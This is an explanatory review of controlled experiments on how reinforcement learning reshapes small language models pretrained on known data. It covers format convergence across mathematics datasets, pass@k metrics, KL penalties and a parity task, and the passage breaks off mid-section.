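# Reinforcement learning after pretraining on fully known data: what controlled experiments with small language models show

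## What these experiments are and why the pretraining data must be known

Developers first pretrain a language model to continue text, and often finish with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. To study how RL depends on pretraining, several research groups have pretrained small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) on data they designed or fully catalogued, fine-tuned them with RL, and compared the models' outputs with the pretraining data.

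These experiments test whether RL builds new reasoning procedures or only raises the probability of behaviours already latent in the base model, meaning the model after pretraining and before RL. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pose this question in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. If RL only raises those probabilities, the pretraining data limit what the finished model can do, and enough study of the base model would reveal every behaviour in advance. If RL can also assemble known steps into procedures that the base model almost never produces, a catalogue of the base model's behaviour would not cover everything the finished model can do.

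### Pretraining, fine-tuning and rewards

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. It does this for right and wrong answers alike. If 60% of the worked solutions in the data are computer code and the rest are prose, a model that predicts the data well will write about 60% of its solutions in code.

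Software generates an answer by drawing one token from the model's probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a base model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a question. An output mode is a recognisable kind of answer, such as code or prose, that accounts for some share of the total probability.

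Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on chosen example answers. In RL fine-tuning, the model samples several answers to a question, called rollouts, and a reward function scores them, so no example answers are needed. In *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025), the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward. It checks only the final answer, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning gets full credit, and a sound solution with a slip in its last line gets none.

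The training step is usually a policy gradient update ("policy" is the RL term for the model that chooses the tokens). For every token in a rollout, the algorithm computes the change in weights that would make the token more probable, then multiplies it by the rollout's advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout's tokens, and a negative one lowers it. The calculation uses only answers that the model sampled.

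Proximal policy optimization (PPO) discourages large changes to the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated updates on the same samples often changed the policy destructively. PPO therefore computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the version with this band averaged 0.82, and the version with nothing to discourage large changes averaged −0.39. PPO also trains a second network, the value function, to estimate how much reward to expect.

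*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function, often a network about as large as the model itself. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the case where rewards are 0 or 1 ("RLVR" is RL with verifiable rewards). If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal. This is one reason to use large groups. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 answers per question, and *Reinforcement Learning from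 Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the wider subject, explains that GRPO often draws far more samples per prompt than other methods because it judges each answer only by comparison with the others in its group.

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is simpler. The experimenter samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. Expert iteration repeats this cycle. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the model generates 64 answers to each training problem, the experimenters remove duplicates among the correct ones, and each round of fine-tuning starts from the base model. RFT lowers the probability of wrong answers only indirectly, by raising the probability of correct ones. In *DeepSeekMath*, RFT that kept sampling from the current model beat RFT that sampled only from the starting model, and GRPO beat both.

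Many RL runs also include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the starting one. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, taken over answers the trained model writes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why the penalty is needed. Without it, the objective is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best-scoring answers, even if that means always giving the same answer.

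### Reading a gain in accuracy

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with one sampled answer. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the usual way to estimate it. Draw n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is

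1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one, and the average over problems is pass@k. Their code-writing model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The second figure supposes an oracle that picks out the working program, so pass@k measures what is somewhere in the model's output and not what a user would receive. Majority voting (maj@k) needs no oracle: it takes the most common final answer among the k samples.

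These numbers can change independently. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts, which gives it a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If RL raises the 5% to 60%, pass@1 on that problem grows twelvefold while pass@64 hardly changes. Majority voting can improve too, because a correct answer that used to be less common than some wrong answer is now more common. *DeepSeekMath* found that RL raised maj@k but not pass@k on two sets of mathematics problems. It concluded that RL seemed to promote correct answers already among the model's likely outputs rather than improve its fundamental capabilities.

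Later papers used this pattern as a test. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) treats a large gain at small k with little gain at large k as the signature of amplification, in which an output mode that the base model already produces becomes more probable. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes RL as sharpening existing abilities when it improves pass@1 but not pass@128. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) calls RL an amplifier where the starting model caught up with the RL model by 32 samples, and a synthesizer where a gap remained at 512 samples.

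This test seems to us more reliable for identifying an amplifier than a synthesizer, if "synthesizer" means that the solutions were absent before. A starting model that catches up at 32 samples already had the solutions, but one that still trails at 512 may produce them once in ten thousand samples. As Qu points out, no finite number of samples can distinguish a very small probability from zero. Two smaller problems are that a model can score at large k by guessing on tasks with few possible answers, and that a comparison at a single sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are drawn, can favor one end of the curve. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

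### What pure reweighting would look like

Two idealised rules describe what RL would do if it only reweighted, and the experiments are easier to judge with them in hand.

The first covers RL with a KL penalty of strength b. Write p(x) for the starting model's probability of answer x and r(x) for its reward. Training tries to maximise the expected reward minus b times the KL divergence from p. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible distribution is

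p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/b) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats for AI agents, is short. Substituting p* into the objective turns it into a constant, b·log Z, minus b times the divergence between the trained model and p*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies exactly at p*. With a reward of 0 or 1, every correct answer gains the same factor exp(1/b) over every wrong one. The factor is about 2.7 for b = 1 and about 22,000 for b = 0.1.

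The second rule covers refitting on correct samples, as in RFT. Discarding the wrong answers leaves each output mode with examples in proportion to its old share of the outputs times its accuracy. If a model reproduces this filtered set, each mode's new share is that product divided by the sum of the products over all modes.

Suppose a base model writes 60% of its answers in format A and 40% in format B, and that answers in format A are right 20% of the time and those in format B 50% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 12 are correct and in format A, and 20 are correct and in format B. After one round, format B's share of the outputs equals its share of the correct answers, which is 20/32, or 62.5%. If each format keeps its accuracy, further rounds give the following results.

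| Rounds of refitting | Share of format A | Share of format B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 32.0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 80.6% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 91.2% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 49.5% |

Pass@1 rises from 32% towards 50%, although the model has not improved at either format. Pass@k may fall because the model no longer solves problems that it could solve only in format A.

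This result depends heavily on the assumption of constant accuracy. The assumption fits a model that learns only the format of the surviving answers and is then given new questions. A model that also reproduced the surviving answers would be right every time on the questions it trained on, so a second filter would remove nothing and B would stay at 62.5%. The KL rule gives B the same share. If the accuracies hold on every question, a small b gives B 62.5% of the outputs and makes almost all outputs correct. The KL optimum therefore does not by itself drive a model into a single format, yet Zhao and colleagues saw their models converge on one.

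Both rules leave a probability of zero at zero. The KL rule multiplies the base model's probabilities, so it cannot raise the probability of an answer that the base model cannot produce, and a format with no correct samples contributes nothing to the filtered set. Both rules also preserve the ratio between equally rewarded outputs. Two correct answers whose probabilities start at three to one keep that ratio under the KL rule, and two formats of equal accuracy keep their relative shares under refitting. A change in the ratio shows that something besides the reward and the starting probabilities affected the result.

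Reweighting can also make very rare answers common, because standard language models never assign a probability of exactly zero and the factor exp(1/b) can be enormous. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts. With b = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the KL optimum favours correct answers over wrong ones by roughly 485 to 1. But training must first sample a correct answer. At 64 rollouts per group, that would take more than 15,000 groups on average, and until then the outcome reward would provide no learning signal. Qu therefore uses "effective" support, meaning that correct solutions are frequent enough to find within a feasible budget, rather than support in the strict mathematical sense.

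The rules also treat each answer as a separate entry in a table, with its own probability to raise or lower. A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so an update that rewards one two-step solution also changes the probability of other two-step solutions, and perhaps of three-step ones not yet sampled. Most claims that RL creates something rely on this effect. They concern composition, the chaining or merging of atomic skills (single operations that the model was taught directly) into a procedure that its training never demonstrated.

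### Why a model such as Qwen cannot settle it

An experimenter can say that RL composed a procedure, rather than amplified it, only if they know that the procedure was missing from the pretraining data. For most models that researchers fine-tune, nobody outside the developer knows whether it was. Zhao and colleagues single out Alibaba's Qwen models, which RL studies use heavily, because Alibaba has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in their pretraining data.

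Alibaba has outlined how it made the pretraining data for its Qwen models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation. Earlier Qwen2 models wrote some of the mathematics and code in this data, and reward models, one of them proprietary, filtered it. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) adds that a Qwen2 model extracted and refined existing question-and-answer pairs and generated new ones. A later version of the corpus includes text from a mathematics model that had already gone through post-training, the stage that includes RL. The label "base model" is therefore a little misleading here, because the pretraining text of one generation may contain habits that the previous generation learned in post-training.

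Suppose that after RL, Qwen begins to solve problems by a method it hardly ever used before. The pretraining corpus may have contained thousands of worked examples of the method, even though the usual style of prompt failed to elicit it, or it may have contained only the separate steps. RL would be amplifying an existing method in the first case and composing a new one from those steps in the second, but the rise in accuracy could look identical. Drawing more samples from the base model helps, but it can still miss a method that the model uses very rarely. Zhang and colleagues make the same complaint about opaque corpora in general, that researchers cannot tell which basic operations the base model has already learned. They think this explains much of the conflict in the literature, including the dispute over large models that Yue and colleagues began in 2025.

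### Three degrees of control

Researchers have responded in three ways, which differ in how much they know about what the model has seen.

The strictest way to know the pretraining data is to generate it with a program. Zhang and colleagues build word problems from graphs in which each node is a quantity and each edge a dependency, so they can set the exact number of arithmetic operations. They pretrain models with 100 million parameters (adjustable weights) on problems with two to ten operations, with no overlap between the data for different training stages. If a model later solves a problem with fourteen operations, they know it saw no problem with that many during pretraining. They can also parse its solution and check each step against the graph, which lets them detect right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Abdulsalam and colleagues get similar control with a small formal grammar,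 where a program can check every rewriting step. The data in both cases are less realistic, because the models see only one family of puzzles, with none of the redundancy and mess of human text.

Zhao and colleagues instead train models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from random weights on open datasets that they can list in full. Their mixtures combine mathematical documents with several collections of worked problems, such as TinyGSM, a set of 12.3 million problems with solutions in code. Training on such data is much closer to ordinary practice. Each collection has its own tags and formatting, so the researchers can search the model's outputs to see which collection an answer resembles. But they don't know every procedure in the data, because other language models wrote the worked solutions and no one has catalogued the reasoning patterns in millions of them. The design is strong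 for studying format but weaker for testing whether a particular line of reasoning is new.

The loosest form of control is to take a public model with unknown pretraining and teach it made-up skills. Qu defines two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Supervised training can teach the model F alone, both operations separately, or some combinations of them, and RL follows. The experimenter gets a model that already handles language and knows exactly how often these operations appeared in its training under these names, but doesn't know what else was in the pretraining data. That data very probably included code that rotates strings and adds digits, and quite possibly code that does one after the other, so the model may already have been able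 to carry out one instruction after another, even though the names are new to it.

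## Three mathematics datasets in one pretraining mixture

Zhao and colleagues counted how often their models answered in the style of each pretraining dataset before and during RL. In almost every run, RL led the model to answer in a single style within the first pass over the training questions. That style was often the one in which the base model was most accurate, but in a few runs it was a less accurate one. Those few runs are the hardest to explain if RL only reweights what the base model already does.

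### How the format of an answer reveals its dataset

Nearly all the 150M and 1B models trained on two collections of mathematical documents, FineMath-3+ and Algebraic-Stack, plus some combination of three question-and-answer datasets. Other language models generated all three question-and-answer datasets from the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Two of the three also drew on the training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems.

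| Dataset | Question–solution pairs | Model that wrote the solutions | Form of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | A Python function |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Prose with a boxed final answer |

The researchers varied the mixture by repeating a dataset. A model trained on "4× OpenMathInstruct1" went through that dataset four times, or 7.2 million pairs counting repeats.

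A TinyGSM solution is always a function called simple_math_problem, which begins with a copy of the question and ends by returning a variable called result. An OpenMathInstruct1 solution encloses its code in a distinctive pair of tags. The researchers searched the models' outputs for the function name and the tags, labelled all other outputs "Text", and assumed that these outputs mostly followed OpenMathInstruct2.

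A program grades a code answer by running the code and comparing the result with the known answer. For prose, it extracts the final answer from the text. A code answer only has to set up the right calculation, because Python does the arithmetic, while a prose answer also has to get the arithmetic right. This probably favours code in a model too small to calculate reliably.

RL followed pretraining with no SFT in between. The main experiments used PPO on questions from the GSM8K training set for ten epochs (passes over the questions), with eight rollouts per question. Zhao and colleagues then measured formats and accuracy on the GSM8K test set. Their pass@1 uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, while pass@64 and majority@64 use answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Greedy decoding can exaggerate a change of format, because the answer switches entirely to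 code once code becomes even slightly more probable than prose as its opening.

### One format within the first epoch

The clearest example is the 150M model pretrained on all three datasets. Its outputs converged on the TinyGSM format within the first epoch of PPO, when pass@1 also rose the most. Fine-tuning improved majority@64 by about 5%, but pass@64 declined towards the end. Models of the same size pretrained on TinyGSM and only one of the other two datasets also converged on TinyGSM.

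This is the usual pattern of amplification. Pass@64 may have fallen because RL removed a format that the base model needed to solve some questions, but Zhao and colleagues do not report which questions the model stopped solving. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in public models. As RL progressed, training on some problems made the base model's correct answers to other problems less likely, and pass@256 eventually fell below its starting value.

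RL does not always cause such a decline, even in models trained from scratch. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to a 1B base model, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. Pass@32 fell during RL only when SFT on worked solutions came first. They suggest that when a model has already seen solutions to the same questions, RL can do little except refine them. Zhao and colleagues' models had no SFT stage, but their pretraining data contained millions of solutions derived from the GSM8K training questions, which may have had the same effect.

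The strength of the KL penalty also affected how many formats survived. When the coefficient was raised from the default 0.001 to 0.01, the model trained on all three datasets still wrote mostly in the TinyGSM format, but some prose remained. Pass@1 ended at a similar level and pass@64 stayed stable. Removing the penalty gave much the same results as the default.

At these coefficients, the KL penalty for dropping a format is very small. Suppose TinyGSM answers make up 30% of a base model's correct answers. Moving from the full range of correct answers to correct TinyGSM answers alone adds a penalty of the coefficient times ln(1/0.3). At a coefficient of 0.01, that is about 0.012 of reward, or 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. At 0.001, it is a tenth of that. The optimum would keep the prose answers in either case, but at 0.001 the penalty is apparently too weak to counter whatever drives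 the model towards one format.

This kind of convergence also occurs outside the from-scratch setting. *ARM2* (2025) describes a model that learned five reasoning formats through SFT. GRPO tends to favour the most accurate format disproportionately, which the paper calls "format collapse". To keep the other formats from disappearing, its training method gives a larger reward to formats that the model samples less often.

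### Which format takes over

The runs with a mixture of formats ended as follows under PPO with the default KL penalty.

| Model | Question-and-answer data | Dominant format after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 150M | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1, OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code |
| 150M | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code |
| 150M | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code |
| 150M | TinyGSM, 4× OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code |
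| 150M | TinyGSM, 8× OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| 1B | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1, OpenMathInstruct2 | Prose |
| 1B | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | Prose |
| 1B | TinyGSM, 4× OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

TinyGSM was generally the most accurate format in the 150M base models, so most runs at that size are consistent with a simple explanation: RL moves a model to its most accurate format. The two mixtures that differ only in the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 test this explanation.

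With 4× OpenMathInstruct1, the base model wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, even though OpenMathInstruct1 supplied only about 37% of the pairs from the two datasets. Within the first epoch of PPO, the TinyGSM format became the more common of the two, and the model ended up writing mostly TinyGSM code.

Under the refitting rule (old share times accuracy), TinyGSM overtakes OpenMathInstruct1 in one round only if it is more than 62/28, or about 2.2, times as accurate. If it is only 1.5 times as accurate, the two formats reach roughly equal shares in the second round, and TinyGSM passes 95% of their combined outputs in the tenth. PPO makes many updates per epoch, so even a modest advantage could produce the reversal that Zhao and colleagues saw. The 4× run is consistent with the rule but is a weak test of it, because any lasting advantage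 for TinyGSM would produce the same result.

With 8× OpenMathInstruct1, the base model's outputs had a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate. This time, PPO moved the model almost entirely to OpenMathInstruct1 while overall accuracy dropped. Accuracy fell further near the end of training and finished below that of the 4× model. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of RL fine-tuning.

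The refitting rule cannot produce this result from those starting accuracies. If TinyGSM is more accurate, the ratio of TinyGSM to OpenMathInstruct1 answers has to rise in every round, however rare TinyGSM is at the start. The KL rule cannot produce it either, because its optimum preserves the proportions among correct answers. From a starting ratio of roughly 28 to 62, a more accurate TinyGSM would supply more than 28/90, or 31%, of the correct code answers, but in the actual run TinyGSM answers nearly disappeared.

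The rule could still hold if the model was more accurate on training questions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Zhao and colleagues report that TinyGSM was more accurate on test questions, but the reward comes from training questions. Both datasets derive from the GSM8K training set, but the model had trained on OpenMathInstruct1 eight times and on TinyGSM only once, so it may have memorised enough to do better on the training questions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Under the rule, RL would then favour that format, and test accuracy would fall as a result. This is a conjecture, because the study does not report training accuracy by format, but anyone with the base model could measure it before running any RL.

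The accuracies may also have changed during training, with OpenMathInstruct1 overtaking TinyGSM early on. Chance in the PPO sampling is a less likely cause, because GRPO runs on the same two mixtures ended in the same two formats. A peculiarity of the particular model pretrained on each mixture is harder to rule out.

### A larger model settles on a different format

The 1B model pretrained on all three datasets moved to prose, whereas the 150M model pretrained on the same data moved to TinyGSM code. Prose was the rarest of the three formats in the 1B base model's outputs and was less accurate than TinyGSM code. Both factors in the rule therefore counted against prose, which makes this a more serious exception than the 8× run. The 1B model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 also moved to prose, although TinyGSM code was more accurate at the start.

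The third 1B run is less clear because the paper's descriptions of it conflict. According to the plot's caption, the model amplified OpenMathInstruct1 code, but according to the accompanying text, the 1B models converged on natural language. The caption is probably right, since the mixture contained no OpenMathInstruct2 and the main text lists OpenMathInstruct1 as the larger models' next most common choice after natural language.

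Unlike the 8× run, these runs show no obvious harm from choosing an initially weaker format, and the 1B models finished with higher accuracy than the 150M models trained on the same mixtures. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in natural language, while the smaller one relies on simpler and more predictable code. To account for this, the refitting rule has to drop its assumption of constant accuracy. If prose answers improve faster than code answers during RL, prose can overtake code, provided this happens while the model still writes enough prose for the reward to act on.

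On this account, a format's starting accuracy matters less than how quickly that accuracy improves under RL, which can't be measured from the base model alone. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two model sizes, with three mixed datasets at the larger size. Still, the account qualifies the paper's general claim that the winning format is typically the one in which the base model was most accurate. That claim fits the 150M runs much better than the 1B runs.

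### Improvement within one format

Models with only one question-and-answer dataset improved too, so a change of format cannot explain all the gains. Zhao and colleagues pretrained 150M models on the mathematical documents plus one, two, four or eight passes over TinyGSM. More passes gave higher pass@1, pass@64 and majority@64 after PPO. The model with eight passes also gained the most from PPO and reached almost 60% on GSM8K. But PPO itself did not raise pass@64 in any of these models. It raised majority@64 by 5–10%, so here too it mainly made correct answers that the models could already produce more common.

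The researchers also pretrained a 150M model on four passes over TinyGSM alone, and its accuracy still rose under PPO. To see what had changed, they tracked small features of the model's code. The model increasingly copied the question into the note at the top of the function, left out other comments and settled on one kind of quotation mark around the note.

Some of these habits could plausibly help. Copying the question puts its numbers and conditions next to the code that uses them. The choice of quotation mark also converged, though it should make no difference to the result of the calculation. One style may have spread because it happened to accompany correct answers in the base model, or because one of several equally rewarded outputs can crowd out the rest. Zhao and colleagues show that these features and accuracy rose together. They did not force the base model to use the features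 and measure its accuracy, which would directly test whether any of them caused the improvement.

### GRPO and expert iteration

GRPO also moved models into a single format, but less smoothly. The 150M model pretrained on all three datasets first seemed to be shifting to prose, then switched to the TinyGSM format. Its accuracy fell sharply during the switch and recovered once the outputs had settled. Accuracy also collapsed briefly with other mixtures, but the model with 8× OpenMathInstruct1 never recovered. The early shift towards prose suggests that each format's share and accuracy in the base model do not determine the outcome in advance.

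Raising the KL coefficient to 0.01 preserved some prose under PPO but not under GRPO, which still converged on TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how the two implementations apply the penalty. Their PPO subtracts it from the reward at every token, while their GRPO adds it to the training loss.

Expert iteration produced a much weaker shift than PPO. After three rounds, the 150M model pretrained on all three datasets wrote in the TinyGSM format only slightly more often than before, and it was less accurate than under PPO with a roughly similar number of training samples. The accuracy gap was also large for the model with 8× TinyGSM, which had no competing formats. Its accuracy was still below 45% after three rounds, compared with almost 60% under PPO. Two rounds of expert iteration on three of the 1B models brought small accuracy gains and a modest trend towards prose.

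Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker shift to restarting every round from the base model, whereas PPO keeps updating the same model. This is plausible if a round of fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way to the filtered data. In the earlier example, one format had a base share of 60% and an accuracy of 20%, and the other had a base share of 40% and an accuracy of 50%. If every round restarts from the base model and moves the shares halfway to those in the latest filtered set, the more accurate format levels off at about 59% of the outputs. If each round instead continued from the previous round's model, that format's share would approach 100%.

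Removing duplicates may also have contributed. The refitting rule assumes that an answer appears in the training set as often as the model wrote it. Without duplicates, a solution that the model wrote 30 times counts the same as one it wrote once, which reduces the share of any format whose correct answers are often identical. If TinyGSM code is the more predictable format, it would lose more examples than prose. Zhao and colleagues did not run a version that kept the duplicates, or one that continued from the latest model, so their experiments cannot separate the two causes. They add that repeated training from the base model might be useful when the aim is diverse outputs.

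### Transfer to harder problems

After PPO training on GSM8K questions, the 1B models also improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems not used in their RL training. The figures below are percentages of problems solved. MMQA is another question-and-answer dataset.

| Question-and-answer data | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Majority@64 before | Majority@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
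| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| TinyGSM, 4× OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 22.6 | 26.0 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 | 46.2 | 52.8 |
| All three datasets | 33.4 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 54.6 |
| OpenMathInstruct2, MMQA | 34.6 | 44.4 | 51.2 | 55.0 |

Models that had seen OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points in pass@1, and the other two gained 4 to 5. Both OpenMathInstruct datasets contain problems modelled on MATH, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the pretraining data resemble the new problems. The figures support this only for OpenMathInstruct2, since the model with 4× OpenMathInstruct1 gained slightly less in pass@1 than the model with TinyGSM alone.

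Some of these gains might come from a switch from code to prose, since TinyGSM covers only grade-school problems and its format may suit competition problems poorly. But this can't be the main explanation in every case, because the model trained on OpenMathInstruct2 and MMQA gained 9.8 points even though its question-and-answer data contained neither of the two tracked code formats.

Training can also raise scores by making answers easier to extract, a subtler effect of format that is harder to exclude. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) scored answers both strictly, enforcing the required answer format, and leniently. GRPO on GSM8K raised MATH-500 accuracy by 13 points under strict scoring but only 3 under lenient scoring, so most of the apparent transfer in that experiment came from easier extraction. Zhao and colleagues do not give a comparable breakdown.

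They do offer evidence that the reasoning improved. They took the MATH-500 questions that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview classify the original errors. The options included arithmetic slips, misuse of a formula and incomplete answers. For most of the models, the most common categories were misread questions and faulty algebra or logic, which suggests that the gains went beyond better arithmetic and more complete answers. But the analysis left out questions that went from right to wrong. Any two imperfect solvers will disagree on some problems, and the first solver's errors on those problems will include misreadings even if the second is no better at reading questions. Comparing the errors in both directions would have been more informative.

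RL on the MATH training questions improved MATH-500 scores less than RL on GSM8K did, even though the MATH questions resemble the test more closely. Pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 33.4% to 39.8% for TinyGSM with OpenMathInstruct2, and from 34.6% to 42.8% for OpenMathInstruct2 with MMQA. Zhao and colleagues lacked the computing resources to tune these runs and kept the GSM8K settings, which may explain the difference. Harder questions also produce fewer correct rollouts for PPO to reinforce.

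PPO on GSM8K produced mixed results on AIME, a much harder American high-school competition. After this training, no model solved more than two of the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024 with greedy decoding. On the full set from 1983 to 2024, the model pretrained on TinyGSM with OpenMathInstruct2 improved from 2.47% to 6.54% in pass@1 and from 26.37% to 37.41% in pass@64. Zhao and colleagues warn that the older problems may overlap with MATH, from which two of the pretraining datasets derive.

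The rise in pass@64 on AIME contrasts with the decline on GSM8K, but amplification of solutions the models could already produce could explain it. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of its attempts has a 27% chance of at least one success in 64, and doubling the rate to 1% raises that chance to 47%.

The pass@64 figures for the recent problems are less reliable. For TinyGSM with OpenMathInstruct2, the base model scores 0% in the table for RL on GSM8K and 10% in the table for RL on MATH, although both scores should be for the same model before any RL. For OpenMathInstruct2 with MMQA, the two figures are 8.89% and 0%. Two rows may have been swapped, but the discrepancies are as large as some of the reported gains.

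### What format tracking can miss

The "Text" label applies to any answer without a recognised code marker. Python in a third style would count as text, as would prose modelled on the mathematical documents. In mixtures without OpenMathInstruct2, the label is weak evidence of where an answer's style came from. The two code labels are much more reliable, because a model is unlikely to produce that function name or those tags by accident.

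Even a reliable label identifies only the style of an answer, so a model may write in the TinyGSM format and still draw on what it learned from other data. There is some evidence of this at the 1B scale. The model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 ended up answering in prose, but its final GSM8K accuracy was higher than that of both the model pretrained on OpenMathInstruct2 and MMQA and the model pretrained on TinyGSM alone. The code solutions may have taught it something useful about word problems that it kept after it stopped writing code, although the mixtures also differ in other ways.

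Format and reasoning can vary independently. One OpenMathInstruct1 question concerns a girl who loses half of her 18 crayons and buys 20 more. A TinyGSM function, tagged code and a paragraph of prose could all halve 18 and add 20, while two TinyGSM functions could solve a longer problem in quite different ways. If RL had led a model to combine familiar steps in a way absent from its data but still write a TinyGSM function, the search for function names and tags would have counted the result as an ordinary TinyGSM answer.

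The overall share of each kind of answer can stay the same while the questions that receive it change. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a public model two strategies for arithmetic puzzles, and during RL the model learned to use each strategy on the type of puzzle it suited. With equal numbers of the two types, each strategy still accounted for about half of the outputs, even as accuracy rose above 95%. In most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the model had converged almost entirely on one kind of answer by the end, which leaves little room for such sorting. In the runs with a higher KL penalty, however, the remaining prose answers may have been concentrated on the questions where prose worked best.

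## Parity of bits: rare long answers among common short ones

Zhao and colleagues' runs test the refitting rule (old share times accuracy) only loosely, because the accuracy of each format on the training questions is unknown. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that removes most of this uncertainty. The task's answers come in a long form, which transformers learn easily, and a short form, which they can hardly learn at all. When long answers are rare in the pretraining data, the base model scores no better than chance under greedy decoding, but a short run of RL can raise its accuracy to 100%.

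### Long and short answers to the same question

The input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct answer is their product, called the parity, which is −1 if the list contains an odd number of −1s and +1 otherwise. A short answer consists of the parity and an end marker. A long answer lists the running products, starting with the first bit, then the product of the first two bits, and so on up to the parity. For the bits +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the short answer is −1 and the long answer is +1, −1, +1, +1, −1. A fraction p of the pretraining examples have long answers and the rest have short ones. Nothing in the input indicates which form will follow.

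The short form is hard because flipping any one bit flips the parity, so a model that uses only 49 of 50 bits does no better than guessing. Neural networks usually learn by improving on partial solutions, but parity has no useful partial solutions. Researchers believe that standard networks need a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. The long form breaks the problem into easy steps, since each token is the previous token multiplied by one input bit.

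Even a shallow transformer can represent the parity of any number of bits, but finding the right weights from short answers takes too many examples. The model also cannot memorise the answers, because every training batch contains newly drawn inputs and 50 bits have about 10^15 combinations.

### Why greedy decoding hides the long answers

Suppose a base model has learned to write long answers correctly and reproduces the proportions of the two forms, but can only guess when it writes a short answer. At a sampling temperature of 1, it gives a long answer with probability p, which is always right, and a short answer with probability 1 − p, which is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

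p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

For p = 0.25, this is 62.5%.

Greedy decoding gives a different result, which depends on the first two tokens. Let x₁ and x₂ be the first two input bits. Every long answer starts with x₁. A short answer starts with the parity, which the model cannot predict, so the model assigns probability 1/2 to it being x₁. The total probability that the first token is x₁ is p + (1 − p)/2, which is again (1 + p)/2. This is more than half for any p above zero, so greedy decoding always starts with x₁.

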